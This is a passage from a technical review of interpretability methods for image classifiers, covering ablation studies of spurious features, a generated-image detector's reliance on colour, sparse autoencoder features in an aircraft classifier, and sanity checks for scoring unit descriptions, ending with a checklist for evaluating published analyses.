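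A standard ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.4% of the images in the class "drake", a male duck. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Averaged over classes, four standard classifiers lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

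In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise in at least one spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20% more than noise in at least one core region. This criterion is lenient because it can compare a class's most damaging spurious region with its least damaging core region. The same amount of noise may also affect accuracy differently depending on the region, because it stands out more on smooth water than on feathers. Singla and Feizi did repeat the comparison with the total amount of noise matched between regions, and found similar trends.

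The drake result is good evidence that the classifier depends on the bird's surroundings. It is weaker evidence about units, because the units came from the robust network and the noise test used a standard one. Nobody measured how much of the 41.5-point drop passed through any unit of the standard network. Running both steps on the same network, with the water unit held at its original value, would show how much of the drop depends on that unit.

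### Colour in a detector of generated images

Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection*, ablated the units whose visualisations they studied. They used a ResNet-50 that distinguishes real photographs from generated images. Its generated training images all came from ProGAN, yet it also detected images from six other generators. They wanted to know which cue the generators had in common.

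Heatmaps of the detector's decisions didn't help because the marked pixels looked random, although the same methods marked the eyes and whiskers of generated cats when applied to an ImageNet classifier. Chandrasegaran and colleagues therefore ranked the detector's roughly 27,000 channels. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to divide each "generated" score among the channels of a layer. Each channel's score was its positive relevance divided by the sum of the layer's absolute relevances, averaged over 1,000 ProGAN images. If the relevances in a layer are 6, −2 and 2, the first channel scores 6 / 10 = 0.6 and the second scores 0 because its relevance is negative.

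They then set 114 channels to zero and counted how many generated images the detector still caught.

| Channels removed | ProGAN | StyleGAN2 | BigGAN | StarGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 114 highest-ranked | 3.2% | 11.3% | 18.3% | 35.9% |
| 114 random | 96.1% | 96.9% | 85.0% | 91.7% |
| 114 lowest-ranked | 100% | 95.0% | 85.1% | 89.3% |

Removing the top channels took away most of the detector's ability to tell generated images from real ones. Without those channels, it called nearly everything real. This could have happened because every score fell below the cut-off for "generated", even if the detector still ranked generated images above real ones as well as before. But average precision, which depends only on the ranking, was between 55% and 73% for images from the seven generators without the top channels, compared with 88% to 100% without random ones.

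To picture each top channel, they traced relevance back to the pixels from the position where the channel's relevance was highest. Many channels picked out regions of a particular colour, whichever generator had made the image. So they turned the images grey, and the median probability that the detector gave to "generated" fell by more than 89% for every generator it had not trained on.

They also compared each channel's strongest activation on colour images with its strongest on grey copies, using a statistical test on the medians. The difference was significant for 68% to 87% of the top channels, depending on the generator. In a second detector, an EfficientNet-B0, the figure was 37% to 52%. At the 0.05 threshold, about 5% would be significant by chance alone.

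The same edit changed both the channels and the decision, and removing the channels also damaged the decision, which is more evidence than most analyses offer. The analysis still lacks a test that holds the 114 channels at their values from the colour image while the detector processes the grey one. If the probability stays low in that test, colour reaches the decision mainly by another route. It would also help to know how many randomly chosen channels change when an image turns grey, since many channels may be sensitive to colour.

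Chandrasegaran and colleagues also trained new detectors, removing the colour from images half the time. These detectors gave similar probabilities to colour and grey images, and the share of colour-dependent channels in the ResNet-50 fell to between 32% and 56%. Its top channels mostly responded to patterns such as wheels. The task therefore didn't require colour, even though the original detector relied on it. All seven generators are generative adversarial networks, so the result may not hold for other kinds of generator.

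### Sparse features in an aircraft classifier

Both studies worked with channels, many of which are polysemantic. One explanation is that a layer represents more features than it has channels by giving each feature its own mixture of channels. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network designed to recover those mixtures. It converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list.

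Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network that he had trained to recognise 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Its last convolutional stage has 768 channels with maps of 7 × 7, so each photograph gives 49 lists of 768 numbers. If h is one such list, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

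ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z has 8,192 entries, called features, and the four W's and b's hold the learned weights and constants. Training minimises the mean squared difference between ĥ and h, plus 0.01 times the mean size of the entries of z.

The added penalty makes the list sparse. Suppose a layer has two channels, both at 3, and three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder can rebuild (3, 3) from the first two features at 3 each, a total of 6, or from the third alone at about 4.2, so the penalty favours using the third alone.

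A feature can then replace a unit in every step of the method, because it has an activation, top-activating crops and a value one can set to zero. This is useful in newer models, where information about a class is often spread across combinations of neurons. However, the features depend on the autoencoder, and one with a different size or penalty may produce different features. Rebuilding the activations also introduces errors, though Sharma's autoencoder preserved 99.78% of their variance on test images.

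He ranked the features by their average activation over their 50 strongest patches, looked through the top 100, and picked eight with recognisable pictures. These included features for landing gear, cockpits, passenger windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None responded only to the part it pictured. A landing-gear feature, for instance, sometimes responded to engines.

#### Blurring the part and suppressing the feature

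Sharma tested each feature on its 50 strongest patches. He blurred each patch in the photograph, then the 3 × 3 block of patches around it, and repeated both blurs at a random place. He also set the feature to zero inside the network, either at its strongest position or at all 49 positions. To separate the feature's effect from the autoencoder's reconstruction errors, he compared these runs with ones that passed through the autoencoder with no feature changed. The table gives averages over the eight features.

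| Change | Fall in class score | Fall in margin | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.5% |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches around the feature | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur 3 × 3 random patches | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Zero the feature at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Zero the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
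| Zero a random feature everywhere | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |

Blurring the larger region also lowered the feature's activation by 1.578, compared with 0.286 for a random region. The pictures therefore located something that both the feature and the classifier respond to. But zeroing the feature everywhere lowered the margin only about 2% as much as blurring the region did.

The contrast is sharpest for a feature that mostly responds to flap track fairings, the pods under a wing that cover the flap mechanism. When Sharma blurred the 3 × 3 region around it, 54% of predictions changed and the margin fell by 6.3. Zeroing the feature everywhere left the margin unchanged to three decimal places. By the blur test alone, this feature would have looked like the most important of the eight.

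He concluded that the evidence for an aircraft is spread over several features and positions, which fits the results. Some of the gap also reflects how crude the blur is, because a 3 × 3 region covers up to nine of the 49 patches and includes much more than one part. Suppressing groups of related features, or blurring the region while holding the feature at its original value, would help separate the two explanations.

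The random-feature control is weak because most features are zero on any given image and Sharma didn't choose random features that were as active as the eight being tested. Those eight were also hand-picked from one autoencoder on one layer, so their average is little evidence about the other 8,184.

In a vision transformer, choosing the region to blur is harder because attention can bring information to a patch from anywhere in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) compares two ways of finding the patches that cause a feature in CLIP to activate. One selects the patches where the feature is most active, and the other traces the activation back to the input. Inserting the traced patches restored the activation much better than inserting the most active ones, though the gain was modest for features that depend mostly on their own location. Blurring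 only the patch where a feature is active may therefore miss the patches that cause it to activate.

### Scoring a unit's description

Several recent frameworks automatically score how well a written description fits a unit. *CoSy* (2024) gives the description to an image generator and compares the unit's response to the generated images with its response to photographs of random subjects. A description such as "snow" scores well if the generated images of snow activate the unit more than the photographs do.

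In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed that 19 published evaluations of unit descriptions all compare the unit's activation on each image with whether the description fits that image. The evaluations differ mainly in the formula they use for this comparison, and the choice of formula can determine which description scores best.

One example is a unit that responds only to pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall here is the share of activating images that fit the description, and precision is the share of fitting images that activate the unit.

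| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that responds to pets, recall can't distinguish the label "pet" from the broader "animal", and precision can't distinguish it from the narrower "dog". This matters for average pictures because naming a unit from its top-activating crops relies on recall, as does asking people whether a label fits the strongest images.

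#### Two checks that most scores fail

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two sanity checks, both starting from the correct description of a unit. In one, they deleted half of the description's labels at random, as if it were too narrow. In the other, they doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, as if it were too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests.

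Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall failed because adding labels never lowered it. *CoSy* uses two scores, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for separating fitting images from control images and the difference in mean activation between the two sets. Both failed because deleting labels lowered them for only 53% and 60% of real units.

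The failures mostly come from rare features. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on the 100 dog photographs in a collection of 10,000 and 0 on the rest. If half the dog labels are missing, the unit's output still averages 10 on the labelled images and averages 0.05 on the others, so the difference in means falls only from 10 to 9.95. AUC falls only from 1 to 0.997, but intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5 and correlation from 1 to 0.71.

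A good score can also fail because of how the images are sampled. Correlation passed both checks on randomly sampled images, but it failed the second when half of the sample was images that activated the unit most strongly. In a separate test on units with known roles, such as the class units of the last layer, correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones.

*LINE*'s descriptions scored very differently on two measures. Its language model proposes a description, an image generator illustrates it, and the unit's response guides the next proposal, for ten rounds. Across four classifiers and image models, the descriptions had an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the next best method. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledged that this score fails the sanity checks and that *CoSy* relies on the same kind of generated images as *LINE*, so they also calculated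 the correlation over a whole dataset. It averaged 0.047, which was still the highest of the four methods but accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in activation. Part of the shortfall may come from the measurement, because another model estimated how well each image fitted the description. Even so, an AUC near 1 doesn't mean that a description predicts most of the variation in a unit's activation.

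All of these scores concern what activates the unit, so an accurate description would score perfectly even if the classifier ignored the unit. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, considers it more rigorous to test whether a description predicts how changing the feature affects the model's output. For example, if a unit is described as "snow", raising its activation should also raise the "ski resort" score. The experimenter should write down this prediction before running the test.

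### A checklist for published analyses

| What to look for | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| A stated rule for choosing the units | Results that hold only for a few attractive examples |
| Different images for choosing units and for measuring the damage | A large drop that is mostly luck |
| Accuracy on the class, with losses and gains counted separately | Damage to one class that vanishes in the overall average |
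| More than one replacement value | Damage caused by the inserted value |
| Control units from the same layer that are equally active on the test images | A control that changes nothing, such as zeroing features that are already zero |
| Removal of related units as a group | An essential group whose members each look dispensable |
| Crops from the whole range of activations | A second feature that the strongest responses leave out |
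| An average of random crops from the same class | A picture that shows the class whatever the unit responds to |
| A description score that falls for both missing and extra labels | A description that is too narrow or too broad |
| An edit to the pictured feature, with the unit and the class score measured in the same network | A picture from one network used to explain another |
| An equally large edit elsewhere on the subject | A drop that any damage to the image would cause |
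| The same edit with the unit held at its original value | A feature that matters but reaches the decision by another route |
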